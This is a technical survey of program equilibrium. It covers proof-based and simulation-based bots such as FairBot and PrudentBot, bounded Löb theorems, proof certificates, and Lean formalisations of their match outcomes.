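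How much longer than k such proofs must be depends on what S can prove about its own consistency. Let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". S can prove Con(n) for each n by checking every string of at most n symbols, but this takes exponentially many steps. Friedman (1979, unpublished) and Pudlák (1986) showed that the shortest proof of Con(n) has at least n^ε symbols for some ε > 0. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it is an open question whether Con(n) has a proof of about n symbols. They call this the bounded consistency problem.

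The limit on proof length matters when CupodTrollBot(k) plays DUPOC(k). CupodTrollBot(k) defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent's text is exactly CUPOD(k)'s. It finds no such proof about DUPOC(k), so it cooperates. DUPOC(k) cooperates in return only if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates.

If S had a proof of a contradiction slightly shorter than k symbols, every short sentence would have a proof of at most k symbols, and CupodTrollBot's search would succeed. A proof that the search fails can therefore be extended by a few lines into a proof of Con(n) for some n slightly below k. If DUPOC(k) can prove within k symbols that the search fails, both programs cooperate. Otherwise, DUPOC(k) defects and gets 3.

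### PrudentBot with a length limit

PrudentBot, which requires its opponent to cooperate with it and to defect against DefectBot, has the same difficulty. Barasz and colleagues thought in 2014 that their results carry over to programs with limits on proof length, given the right parameters. Critch wrote in 2016 that this "seems inevitable" for the other programs they had described. By 2022 he and his coauthors were less sure, and listed whether a PrudentBot with such a limit exists as an open problem.

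Duclaux and colleagues constructed PrudentBot(k), which cooperates if and only if it finds two proofs in S, each at most k symbols long, one for the cooperation check and one for the DefectBot check. It defects against CooperateBot, as it should.

When PrudentBot(k) plays a copy of itself, the DefectBot check requires a proof that PrudentBot(k) defects against DefectBot. It defects because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and proving that this search fails amounts to proving consistency up to a length of about k. The two copies cooperate if such a proof fits within k symbols and both defect otherwise. The match between PrudentBot(k) and DUPOC(k) also depends on whether a similar proof fits. In GL, PrudentBot cooperates in both matches.

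However, the two versions of PrudentBot differ in more than the limit. The original makes its DefectBot check in PA+1, whereas PrudentBot(k) makes both checks in S. PrudentBot(k) is therefore the counterpart of V, the variant that makes both checks in PA. In GL, V defects against both itself and FairBot. A program with a proof limit could also search for proofs in S+1, which is S plus the axiom that S is consistent, although Duclaux and colleagues write that with limits there is no stronger system to move to, only a larger limit.

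If PrudentBot(k) makes its DefectBot check in S+1, it cooperates with itself for large k:

1. S+1 proves in a single argument that PrudentBot(k) defects against DefectBot for every k. If it cooperated, S would have proved that DefectBot cooperates. S also proves that DefectBot defects, so S would be inconsistent.
2. Applying this argument to a particular k takes only about log k more symbols. For large k the DefectBot check therefore succeeds, and S can prove that it does.
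3. Only the cooperation check remains. So S proves, for all large k, that if there is a proof of at most k symbols that PrudentBot(k) cooperates with itself, then it does.
4. By the bounded Löb theorem, PrudentBot(k) cooperates with itself for large k.

The 2014 claim is therefore right about this match, as long as the parameters include the theory used for each check. Critch and colleagues ask for a version of GL that tracks proof lengths at every box, which would help determine whether the claim is right about every modal agent.

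### Twelve programs

Duclaux and colleagues analyzed the matches among twelve programs: the six in the columns below, four that simulate their opponents, and two trolls, each of which defects only against one particular program. There are 78 pairs, counting each program's match against itself. The researchers determined the outcomes of 69 and showed how the other nine depend on whether certain proofs fit within k symbols. A computer has checked all the arguments.

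The table lists the row program's action first and assumes that both programs share a large limit k. An asterisk marks an outcome that holds if there is no proof within k that the relevant search failed. PrudentBot, which here makes both checks in S, is not one of the twelve.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DUPOC | CUPOD | CIMCIC | DIMDID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
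| **DefectBot** | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| **DUPOC** | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C | C, C | D, C* |
| **CUPOD** | C, C | D, D | C, D | D, D | C, D* | D, D |
| **CIMCIC** | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C* | C, C | D, C |
| **DIMDID** | C, C | D, D | C, D* | D, D | C, D | D, D |
| **PrudentBot** | D, C | D, D | D, D* | D, C* | D, D* | D, C* |

All nine conditional pairs involve DUPOC or CIMCIC, which cooperate only if they find a proof. In GL these two are the same program, but with length limits the paper settles different matches for each. The exchange argument settles DUPOC against CUPOD and CIMCIC against DIMDID, because in each pair one program is the other with C and D exchanged. It leaves three possible outcomes for CIMCIC against CUPOD. If CIMCIC finds its proof, both cooperate. If it doesn't, and CUPOD proves that CIMCIC defects, both defect. If neither finds a proof, CIMCIC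 defects and CUPOD cooperates.

For all nine pairs, the calculation on the chain of worlds gives the outcome that holds if no proof that a search failed fits within the length limit. This is because in GL no program can ever confirm that another's search has failed. One of the nine matches would come out differently only if a program found a short proof that another's search had failed.

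## Can programs simulate each other instead of proving things?

A program that can read its opponent's source code can also run it. If two programs run each other and copy the result, they never finish, but a small amount of randomness is enough to prevent this.

### The ε-grounded FairBot

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed the ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, this program cooperates without simulating anything. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program against the FairBot and copies the opponent's action.

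Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.05. Row's program draws a random number and cooperates immediately if it is below 0.05, which happens 5% of the time. This time the number is higher, so the program runs Column's program. The simulated Column also draws a higher number, so it runs Row's program again. This new run draws a number below 0.05 and cooperates. The simulated Column copies this action, and Row's program copies the simulated Column, so Row cooperates. Column's real program goes through a separate chain of runs that also ends with a run that cooperates immediately, so both players cooperate with probability 1.

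The chance of at least n nested runs is 0.95ⁿ, so the expected number is 0.95 + 0.95² + …, or 0.95/0.05 = 19. In general, the expected number is (1 − ε)/ε. Only about 0.6% of chains reach 100 nested runs.

The run that cooperates outright corresponds to world 0 in FairBot's matches, where FairBot cooperates with everyone. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. He also shows how to turn strategies for other repeated two-player games into programs for a single game, as long as the strategies respond only to the opponent's last action.

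### When defection pays

Suppose Column submits the ε-grounded FairBot and Row submits a program that cooperates with it with probability p. Column's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. With the usual payoffs, Row gets 2 if Column cooperates, plus 1 if Row defects. Row's expected payoff is therefore

2(ε + (1 − ε)p) + (1 − p) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If ε is at most 1/2, Row can't do better than p = 1, so two ε-grounded FairBots are a program equilibrium. This limit on ε depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 4 for defecting against a cooperator, which raises the limit to 2/3.

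The ε-grounded FairBot can be exploited slightly, because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. For ε = 0.05, DefectBot gets 1.1 on average and the ε-grounded FairBot gets 0.95. This is the worst case, because against an opponent that cooperates with probability p, the ε-grounded FairBot's probability of cooperating exceeds p by ε(1 − p), which is never more than ε.

### Why three players break it

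Suppose three programs each cooperate outright with probability ε, and otherwise run both of the others and cooperate only if both do. Each run starts 2(1 − ε) others on average, those start 4(1 − ε)² more, and so on. The expected total number of runs is finite only if 2(1 − ε) < 1, so ε must be above 1/2.

For smaller ε, the programs may never finish. Let h be the probability that a run halts. It halts if it cooperates outright or if both of the runs it starts halt, so

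h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε), and the halting probability is the smaller of the two. The probability of halting without any nested runs is ε, and as more levels of nesting are allowed, it rises towards the smaller solution without passing it. For ε = 0.05, a run halts only about 5% of the time. At ε = 1/2, it halts with probability 1, but the expected number of runs is still infinite. With n players, the expected number is finite only if ε is above (n − 2)/(n − 1), which is 3/4 for five players.

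Such a large ε can make defecting the better choice. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, describes a three-player dilemma in which each cooperator gives 1 to every player, including themselves, and each defector keeps 2. A player who defects gains 1 but loses 1 for each other player who defects in response. Each of the two others does so with probability 1 − ε, so the expected loss is 2(1 − ε), which is less than 1 if ε is above 1/2. In this game, the programs have a finite expected running time only when defecting is the better choice.

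Each program can instead run just one of the other two, chosen at random, and copy its action, so each run starts at most one more. If one player always defects, each of the others defects with probability (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), which is about 90% for ε = 0.05. This is enough to deter defection as long as ε is at most 1/3.

Copying works here because defecting punishes everyone, so it doesn't matter who defected first. In another of the paper's games, players 2 and 3 can each gain 5 by defecting. If the other defects in return, the first defector loses 3. Player 1 can also take 3 from either of them, but must give it to the other. Deterring a defection requires both punishments, because each one alone takes away only 3 of the 5 gained, while together they take away 6. But if player 1's program runs player 3's program and the result is defection, player 3 may only be punishing player 2, so player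 1 can't tell whom to punish.

### Choosing the depth first

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by having each program set the depth of its simulation before it runs anything. Each program receives an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. It then computes T, the count of numbers that come before the first one below ε.

If T is 0, the program acts immediately. Otherwise it runs every player's program on shortened copies of the list, each with one to T numbers removed from the front. Programs of the same kind get smaller counts from these lists, so no chain of nested runs is longer than T. The program then chooses an action based on every player's actions at all earlier steps, which also show who defected first. These programs halt against each other with probability 1, for any number of players and any ε above 0.

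If the programs don't store results, their expected running time is still infinite for ε below 1/2, because they repeat the same runs many times. Storing and reusing each result makes the expected time finite. With three players and ε = 0.05, the programs then take an average of 19 steps with three different runs each, or 57 runs on average.

The payoffs these programs can achieve depend on whether they all read the same list. If they do, they can achieve almost all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's identical texts can. Cooper and colleagues prove that for any payoffs the players could jointly achieve, using a shared lottery if necessary, some program equilibrium yields those payoffs, as long as each player gets strictly more than the others could hold that player down to.

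If each program has its own list, the paper proves the corresponding result, without shared lotteries, only for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. Two such games are the five-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which group FairBots cooperate and the game in which player 1 has to know whom to punish. In the second game, universal cooperation is an equilibrium for ε below 1/6.

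### What separate random numbers can't do

The paper also has an example where separate lists aren't enough. Three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects takes 14, and the pirates who cooperated get nothing. If all three defect, only pirates 1 and 2 get 14. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. Two lawyers ensure that everyone gets 9, but one lawyer can't stop a defector.

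Suppose the programs would all cooperate, but pirate 1 switches to a program that defects with probability 3/4. The program's choice depends on the number just after the first one below ε. Shortening the list doesn't change this number, so the program acts the same way at every step of a simulation. But the other pirates simulate it with their own lists, so each detects the defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other and of what pirate 1 really does.

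- If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so with probability at most 9/16, and pirate 1 gets 9. Otherwise pirate 1 gets 14 three quarters of the time and 10 the rest, or 13 on average. The overall average is at least 10.75.
- If they respond by defecting, pirate 1 still gets 14 whenever pirate 1 defects. The average is at least 10.66.

Pirate 1 gains either way, so universal cooperation isn't an equilibrium. With a shared list, the others would hire lawyers in nearly every case where pirate 1 defects, and pirate 1 would usually get 9.

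Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared random numbers, programs that use their opponents only by running them cannot sustain universal cooperation among the pirates, however elaborate the simulations. The proof excludes programs that run forever once they find that another program has chosen the wrong action. Programs that compare texts can sustain universal cooperation, so simulation achieves strictly less than text comparison in this game. The paper leaves open exactly which outcomes simulation can achieve.

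### Looking for consistent outcomes

Another approach is to work out which combinations of actions fit the players' rules, without running the programs or proving anything about them. In *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) let players submit conditional strategies such as "I cooperate if and only if he does". They call an outcome coherent if every player's action is the one that player's condition prescribes in that outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, there are only four outcomes to check:

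| Row cooperates if and only if | Column cooperates if and only if | Coherent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Column cooperates | 0 = 0 (always) | (C, C) |
| Column cooperates | Row cooperates | (C, C) and (D, D) |
| Column cooperates | Row defects | none |

The same happens in larger groups. Suppose three of five voters vote yes if and only if a majority does, and the other two vote yes if and only if everyone does. Three outcomes are coherent: all vote yes, all vote no, or only the first three vote yes. Checking whether a given outcome is coherent is fast, but deciding whether any coherent outcome exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

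LaVictoire and colleagues objected in 2014 that a game may have several coherent outcomes or none, so the method isn't an algorithm for choosing an action. Van der Hoek and colleagues had already addressed this worry by noting that games can also have several Nash equilibria or none. That is a fair defence of coherence as a way to analyse a game, but a submitted program must output one action. Van der Hoek and colleagues also proved that there is exactly one coherent outcome when no player's decision depends, directly or indirectly, on itself. This result covers tit for tat in a repeated game, but not a single game in which each player's decision depends on the other's.

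They also consider the rule "I cooperate if and only if, given that I cooperate, he does too", and report that mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both coherent. By their own definition, only mutual cooperation is. If both players defect, "if I cooperate, he does" is true because "I cooperate" is false, so both should have cooperated. The rule has no coherent outcome against DefectBot.

FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot avoid the ambiguity because their definitions give the recursion a starting point. For FairBot this is world 0, and for the ε-grounded FairBot it is the run in which the program cooperates outright.

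### Simulation compared with proof

Simulation needs no logic beyond what it takes to run a program. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives the ε-grounded FairBot in a few lines of Python. Simulation also works on programs that are hard to reason about. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a large neural network, where it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output.

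Simulation also usually takes much less computation than searching for proofs. Twenty runs of a fast program take little time, whereas a search for a 100-character proof in an alphabet of 100 characters may have to go through 10²⁰⁰ possible texts. LaVictoire and colleagues describe their proof-based agents as computationally intractable. In 2021, Barasz and colleagues updated their paper's listing to say that nobody had yet proved versions of its results with limits on proof length. But simulation can be slower when the opponent runs for a long time. If the opponent counts to a trillion before cooperating, a simulator has to count as well, while a short proof can establish that the opponent cooperates.

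Duclaux and colleagues call simulation and provability "two sides of the same coin", because a successful simulation is itself a proof of what the program does. This is true if the program doesn't act randomly, but simulating one that does shows only one sample of its behaviour. For example, suppose Row can keep $3 or send it to Column, doubling it to $6, and Column can then keep all $6 or return $4. If Row sends the money whenever one simulation of Column returns $4, Column can profit by keeping all $6 a quarter of the time, which earns it $2.25 on average instead of $2. Cooper and colleagues show that running Column's program twice, and sending the money only if both runs return $4, removes this incentive.

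An opponent that never halts is a more serious problem, because a simulator that runs it never halts either, unless the simulator cooperates outright or has a time limit. Oesterheld's 2022 note assumes that all programs halt or that failing to halt counts as defecting. DUPOC(k) needs no such assumption, because its search always ends and a sound theory can't prove that a program with no output cooperates.

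Proof also extends more easily to larger groups, because group FairBots don't need a shared source of random numbers.

### Do simulators cooperate with provers?

If one player submits FairBot and the other an ε-grounded FairBot, they cooperate. Let p mean that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot whatever random numbers it draws. Oesterheld proves p as follows:

1. If □p, FairBot cooperates, by its definition.
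2. If FairBot cooperates, then p, because the ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot.
3. So □p → p, and p follows by Löb's theorem.

The note does not account for limits on proof length. If DUPOC(k) replaces FairBot, the first two steps hold for every k, so Critch's bounded theorem gives the same result for large k. But the simulator then has to run DUPOC's whole proof search, so simulation no longer saves computation.

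CIMCIC looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. Such a proof follows immediately from the ε-grounded FairBot's definition, so these two cooperate without Löb's theorem.

The standard PrudentBot defects against the ε-grounded FairBot, which fails the DefectBot check because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld's version requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. It therefore cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot if θ is at most 1 − ε (0.95 in the example).

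With this change, any two of the four programs cooperate and form an equilibrium, provided ε is small enough for the payoffs. CliqueBot, which compares texts, defects against all four. Oesterheld finds the result reassuring because the programs cooperate even though people designed them in quite different ways. The result is only about these four programs. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with Filan (2026), Oesterheld said that robustness in this field is still an intuitive idea without a formal definition, which one game theorist had found strange.

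## Is modal logic needed, or is checking proofs directly enough?

"Modal logic is needed" could mean that players need it to act, that people need it to predict how programs will play, or that cooperation depends on the facts about proofs that it describes. Players can act without it. A program that simulates its opponent uses no logic, and FairBot's own code contains no modal logic. People can also predict play without it, though recent work has shown drawbacks to doing so. It is harder to get cooperation that doesn't depend on the facts about proofs.

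### What the players have to do

FairBot with a limit on proof length only has to generate strings and run a proof checker on each one. Its code doesn't need a box operator, a Kripke model or Löb's theorem. When two such programs cooperate, the string that passes the check presumably contains something like Löb's argument, written out in arithmetic, but the checker processes it like any other string.

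The difficulty with checking proofs directly is speed. Suppose proofs use an alphabet of 20 symbols, a computer tests a trillion strings per second, and checking a proof of n symbols takes n² steps.

| Length of proof | Strings to search | Time to search them | Steps to check one proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10¹³ | 10 seconds | 100 |
| 15 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 1 year | 225 |
| 20 | 10²⁶ | 3 million years | 400 |
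| 500 | 3 × 10⁶⁵⁰ | 10⁶³¹ years | 250,000 |

In the online discussion of Barasz and colleagues' paper, a reader asked how well a real PrudentBot would do. Someone replied that a program searching through proofs would always run out of time before finding a Löbian one, so it wasn't worth entering in the tournament then under way. Another reader attributed this view to a participant called orthonormal. Smarter search methods don't try every string, and one suggestion was to start with proofs about the most likely opponents. But the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

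Nobody knows how long the required proofs are, either. Levine lists as an open problem how long the shortest proof of p can be if □p → p has a proof of k symbols. With an explicit answer, programmers would know what limit to set on the search. He suggests, as a first experiment, running the search in a weak theory for two particular programs and recording the smallest limit at which they cooperate.

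Modal logic could make the players faster. The reply about the tournament also described programs that first check whether the opponent's text has a standard form containing a modal formula. If it does, they work out the result of the match with Kripke models, which takes only two or three worlds for two FairBots. Players could instead submit only the formulas and let the organiser work out the results. Both versions give up part of what FairBot achieved, because the programmers have to agree on a format beforehand, though not on a strategy. An ordinary FairBot written in another format would fail the check.

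### Handing over a proof

Players can also avoid the search if one of them already has a proof and gives it to the other to check. At a billion steps per second, checking a 500-symbol proof takes a quarter of a millisecond (see the last column of the table).

A participant in the same online discussion proposed giving everyone a proof that a program will cooperate, since a cooperative program benefits when others can prove this about it. Finding the proof may take a long time, but it only has to be done once. In a tournament, the proof could go at the start of the program's text. The programmer may not have to search for it, because someone who understands why a program cooperates can often write the proof directly. Another participant pointed to languages such as Agda and Idris, in which people write programs together with proofs of what the programs do, and to "proof-carrying code", which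 comes with a proof that the recipient can check.

A program that relies entirely on certificates of this kind defects when it receives none. It gets 3 against a CooperateBot whose author sends no certificate, and it also defects against a FairBot whose author sends none.

The participants pointed out that a proof about a program's code doesn't cover the compiler or the hardware, where someone could hide different behaviour. The recipient can avoid this by running the program on a trusted machine. Even then, they noted, a program can do exactly what its proof promises and still cause harm through its dealings with other computers. One participant thought that software as complex as an emulated human brain would probably never come with a useful proof. Someone else had noted that families of similar programs would have an advantage, because they could reuse what they had already proved about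 each other.

Some true statements may also have no short certificate. Duclaux and colleagues show that certifying that a search failed can take more work than the search. A program that defects only because it found no proof may therefore have trouble showing other players that it defects.

### Two certificates that mention each other

Another problem arises when both players use certificates. The following argument isn't from the literature, but most of it only requires counting symbols.

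Suppose each program receives the opponent's program and a certificate. Column gives Row the certificate c, and Row gives Column the certificate d. Row's program should cooperate only if c proves that Column's program will cooperate. But what Column's program does depends on d. So c has to prove "Column's program cooperates when it receives d", and d has to prove "Row's program cooperates when it receives c".

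Duclaux and colleagues note that, by their measure of length, a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves. A certificate that quotes another in full is longer than the one it quotes, so two certificates can't quote each other in full. Placing the certificates inside the programs' texts doesn't help, because each text would then have to be longer than the other.

A player could refer to a proof by a short name, such as "the first proof of p in alphabetical order", which fits on one line however long the proof is. But to hand over that proof, the player has to find it, which may require the search that certificates were meant to avoid.

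Another solution is to let a mean that *some* certificate would make Row's program cooperate, and let b mean the same for Column's. Row's program cooperates if and only if it receives a proof of b, and Column's if and only if it receives a proof of a. Then a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a, which are FairBot's equations. By Löb's theorem, PA proves both a and b, so both certificates exist.

Column could exploit this rule by submitting a program that cooperates only when it receives a text of at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. Column can easily prove that some text would make this program cooperate, so Column hands over that proof and Row's program cooperates. But Row can't deliver a text that long, so Column's program defects.

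We can close the loophole by making the condition cover *every* suitable certificate. Let S(X, Y) be the sentence "program X cooperates with Y whenever it receives a proof of S(Y, X)". This sentence refers to itself indirectly, and the diagonal lemma guarantees that it exists. Let program X cooperate with Y if and only if it receives a proof of S(Y, X).

- If both players submit programs with this rule, S(X, Y) only restates part of X's own rule. PA can prove it from X's text, and S(Y, X) from Y's. The players exchange these two proofs, and both programs cooperate.
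- DefectBot has no certificate to offer. PA proves S(X, DefectBot), so DefectBot could receive that proof and would still defect. S(DefectBot, X) is therefore false, and has no proof if PA is sound.
- The program that demands 10¹⁰⁰ symbols fails for the same reason. A much shorter proof of S(X, Y) exists, and the program defects when it receives it.

The same proof works against any opponent after the opponent's name is filled in, so a player only has to write it once, as the participant in the online discussion had hoped.

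This exchange doesn't use Löb's theorem. FairBot has to establish that its opponent's search for a proof about FairBot will succeed. Here, each player makes sure that the opponent has the right proof by delivering it. A player who forgets to deliver it may cooperate and get 0. Handing over proofs removes the need for a search and, with a suitable condition, for Löb's theorem, but the exchange still needs self-reference because each program's condition mentions the other's.

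### Artemov's logic of proofs

There is also a modal logic for certificates. □p states only that some proof of p exists. The logician Sergei Artemov replaced the box with terms that name particular proofs, so that t:p means "t is a proof of p". Jäger describes a version of this logic of proofs in which the terms can also stand for other kinds of evidence. Its main laws are:

- **Application.** If t proves p, and s proves p → q, then s·t proves q.
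- **Union.** t + s proves everything that t proves and everything that s proves.
- **Inspection.** If t proves p, then !t proves t:p.
- **Reflexivity.** t:p → p.

The operation "!" is proof checking. If t is a proof of p, written t:p, then !t is a record of checking t line by line, and this record is a proof that t is correct. The inspection principle, t:p → !t:(t:p), is therefore the counterpart of □p → □□p that names the proofs. In Jäger's system, whenever p is a theorem, so is t:p for some term t.

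Reflexivity, t:p → p, is surprising because PA proves □p → p only if it also proves p. But t is one given proof, so PA can check whether it proves p. Suppose t has the code number 5,000. If 5,000 is the code of a proof of p, then PA proves p, and so it proves t:p → p. If it isn't, PA proves that t:p is false, and t:p → p follows.

For each number n, PA can prove "if n encodes a proof of p, then p" by checking n. Proving □p → p would take a single proof that covers every n, and by Löb's theorem PA has one only if it proves p. A player who holds a particular certificate can therefore reason from it inside PA without assuming that PA is sound in general.

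The notation also makes the problem with quoted certificates easier to see. If Row's program contains t in full and Column's contains s in full, their rules are a ↔ t:b and b ↔ s:a, where a and b now mean that Row and Column cooperate. If either player cooperated, both would, and then t and s would each have to be longer than the other, which is impossible. So both players defect for any choice of t and s. If □ replaces t and s, both cooperate. Löbian cooperation depends on each player accepting any proof that the other cooperates, rather than one specified in advance.

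Jäger applies the logic to common knowledge rather than to program games. He adds the law that if t is evidence for p, every player knows p. By inspection, !t is then evidence for t:p, so every player also knows t:p. The statement t:p therefore implies that everyone knows both p and t:p, which is enough to make p common knowledge. The same reasoning applies to the muddy children, with the father's announcement as t.

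Evidence in this sense is stronger than common knowledge, because players can have common knowledge of p without having the particular evidence t. The law is also too strong for many games because it treats all evidence as public, whereas Row may hold a proof that Column has never seen. Jäger considers this assumption unnatural and would prefer a separate notion of evidence for each player, but he reports only first steps toward one.

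### Predicting play with provability logic

A program can act without modal logic, but someone still has to work out what it will do. Barasz and colleagues chose modal agents partly because simple methods can determine the outcomes of their matches without searching for proofs. Mihály Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote software that takes two reasonably simple modal agents and returns the result of their match. A Haskell version is public, and a participant in the discussion noted that it runs PrudentBot and the other programs quickly. Another said it would be feasible to use this code for a tournament between modal formulas.

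According to the paper, these methods also made general theorems much easier to prove. Such theorems cover infinitely many programs, so checking individual matches could not establish them. One example is that every rank-0 modal agent that provably cooperates with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot.

The software still depends on someone asking the right question. When a reader asked whether PrudentBots with theories of different strengths cooperate, the reply was yes, because the authors had checked it formally and with the software. A correction soon added a condition on the theories.

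Provability logic can also help us catch mistakes about programs with length limits. Critch and colleagues had said that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot, and Duclaux and colleagues corrected this with a bounded version of Löb's theorem. A short calculation in GL gives the same correction. Let p mean that DIMCID defects and q that its opponent defects. Without a length limit, DIMCID satisfies p ↔ □(¬p → q). At world 0 every boxed formula is true, so p is true. At world 1 the boxed formula depends only on world 0, where ¬p → q is true because p is, so p is true at world 1 too. By the same reasoning p is true at every later world, so DIMCID defects whatever its opponent does.

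The calculation is easy because GL leaves out a great deal, which sometimes includes details that matter. It can't represent a program that compares texts, a limit on proof length, or a condition about all programs. It also can't describe every theory a program might use. One participant suggested that PrudentBot could make its DefectBot check in set theory, which is much stronger. The reply was that this would be even better in practice, but the modal formalism couldn't express it. A program that checks proofs directly would only need a different list of axioms to do this.

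People can also predict play by reasoning directly about proofs in ordinary mathematics, as Duclaux and colleagues do. Löb's theorem is a theorem about PA, and its proof doesn't require a Kripke model. So GL isn't strictly necessary for prediction, but it is a fast method for the cases it covers and a useful first check for others.

### "Against Modal Logics"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2014 paper, had published a post called "Against Modal Logics" in 2008. It attacks a habit he saw in philosophy of taking possibility and necessity as basic notions and analysing them in terms of possible worlds. He thought this left out what needs explaining, the mental process that makes some things seem possible and others not.

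The objection has little force against GL, because □p abbreviates a sentence of arithmetic about strings and rules, and a computer can check any given proof. The objection is more damaging to the logic of knowledge. Its models specify which worlds each player regards as possible, but not how the player reaches that view. This is also why players in S5 know every consequence of what they know, without having to work anything out.

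In the 2026 discussion, the person who wrote *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* found that a proposed version of PrudentBot failed and decided to stop writing down modal agents directly. They agreed with Yudkowsky that one has to start with an algorithm. Modal logic might then turn out to describe how the algorithm behaves. They still liked Kripke models because these make modal logic feel like running an algorithm.

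In the same discussion, Payor suggested a similar picture in which the worlds are days, □p refers to earlier days, and FairBot's rule becomes "I will cooperate today if you cooperated with me yesterday". On the first day, everything counts as true. The programs then respond to each other until their answers stop changing. Payor borrowed the name "discursive time" for this and liked that the programs can have such a dialogue without a physical clock.

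This is a good description of the calculation, but a FairBot that searches for proofs doesn't carry it out. It searches through strings in order, and no step corresponds to world 0, where PA would be inconsistent. Payor also regards some of the consequences as faults of the translation into provability logic. For example, he calls the difficulty of proving that a program defects a bug in the encoding. If he is right, a better account of the algorithm might need a different logic, or none. Neither he nor the post's author had found such an account.

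### What it costs to go without it

Recent work with Lean gives some idea of how much effort modal logic saves. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, and its kernel checks every step. Writing the theory of program games in Lean means writing out the steps that GL lets people skip.

*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes a Lean library of nine programs that search for proofs of limited length. People wrote the proofs of the outcomes by hand for all 45 matches, including each program's match against itself. The researchers then built a system that turns a description of a strategy in ordinary language into theorems about its matches, and it proved 40 of the 45 outcomes again without help. So once the groundwork exists, most matches are routine. But this test was easier than settling a match whose outcome nobody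 knows, because people had already proved these results.

The library that Duclaux and colleagues describe is larger, with twelve programs and about 159,000 lines of Lean. The authors designed the definitions and statements, while language models wrote most of the code. Development took about two months. The parts differ greatly in size:

| Part of the library | Lines |
|---|---|
| The system S, the programs, and a bounded Löb theorem that still relies on an unproved assumption | 23,000 |
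| Proof of that assumption | 96,000 |
| Outcomes of the matches | 20,000 |
| Programs with only partial information about each other | 14,000 |
| Reading guide and audit | 6,000 |

The researchers needed 96,000 lines, 60% of the library, to prove the assumption that S can verify its own proofs using proofs of limited length, and can prove that it can. In GL this is the law □p → □□p. They therefore still needed GL's laws when working without GL, and had to prove a version of this one that keeps track of proof lengths.

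Proving the outcomes themselves took about 250 lines per pair, compared with a few rows of a table in GL. But the library covers details that GL can't represent, including that nine matches depend on whether certain short proofs exist. The library proves what the programs would do without running their searches, which are finite but would take far too long.

The kernel checks the proofs regardless of who wrote them, so readers don't have to trust the language models. It can confirm that a theorem follows from the definition of a program, but not that the definition describes the intended program, so readers still have to trust the definitions. Duclaux and colleagues reduced the part that readers must examine to ten definitions, on top of an existing library for mathematical logic.

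The two projects probably come from the same group. In September 2026, Levine credited Duclaux and colleagues with a Lean formalisation and an automated system for proving the outcomes of pairs of programs, a description that matches the conference paper. But the larger library seems to be a new development, and the paper about it doesn't cite the conference paper.

According to Duclaux and colleagues, A. M. Berns's ModalAgents, also from 2026, instead formalises Barasz and colleagues' modal agents in Lean without limits on proof length. It therefore supports the original theory but can't be used to determine what happens when a particular limit is too short.

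### Why the laws of provability still matter

Suppose a variant of FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates or a proof that its opponent defects, stops at the first one it finds, and cooperates if that proof shows cooperation. If PA is consistent, it never proves both, so the variant's condition is true in exactly the same cases as FairBot's. One might therefore expect two of these variants to cooperate for the same reason that two FairBots do.

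Let △p mean that there is a proof of p and no earlier proof of ¬p. J. Barkley Rosser used a condition of this kind in 1936. PA can't prove that 0 = 1 has no proof, but it can prove ¬△(0 = 1). This is because there is a proof of 0 ≠ 1, and only finitely many strings come before it. PA can prove that none of these strings is a proof of 0 = 1, so any proof of 0 = 1 would have to come after the proof of 0 ≠ 1.

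As a result, PA proves △(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, although it doesn't prove 0 = 1. Löb's theorem therefore fails for △. Necessitation still holds, so either distribution or the law △p → △△p must fail.

The rules of two such variants are a ↔ △b and b ↔ △a. PA proves that these equations are true if a and b are both 0 = 0, and also if both are 0 = 1. The equations therefore no longer determine whether the two programs cooperate, just as similar equations don't for two players who act on knowledge in S5. Whether the programs cooperate may depend on the order in which they go through the strings.

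When proof length is limited, cooperation also depends on how many symbols it takes to check a proof inside the theory. Suppose the limit is a million symbols and a proof has 40, about twice the base-2 logarithm of the limit. If checking a proof of n symbols takes n² symbols, checking this one takes 1,600, well within the limit. If it takes 2ⁿ, checking this one takes about a trillion, and Critch's argument for cooperation no longer works. There would then be no known reason to expect the programs to cooperate, though this wouldn't show that they defect.
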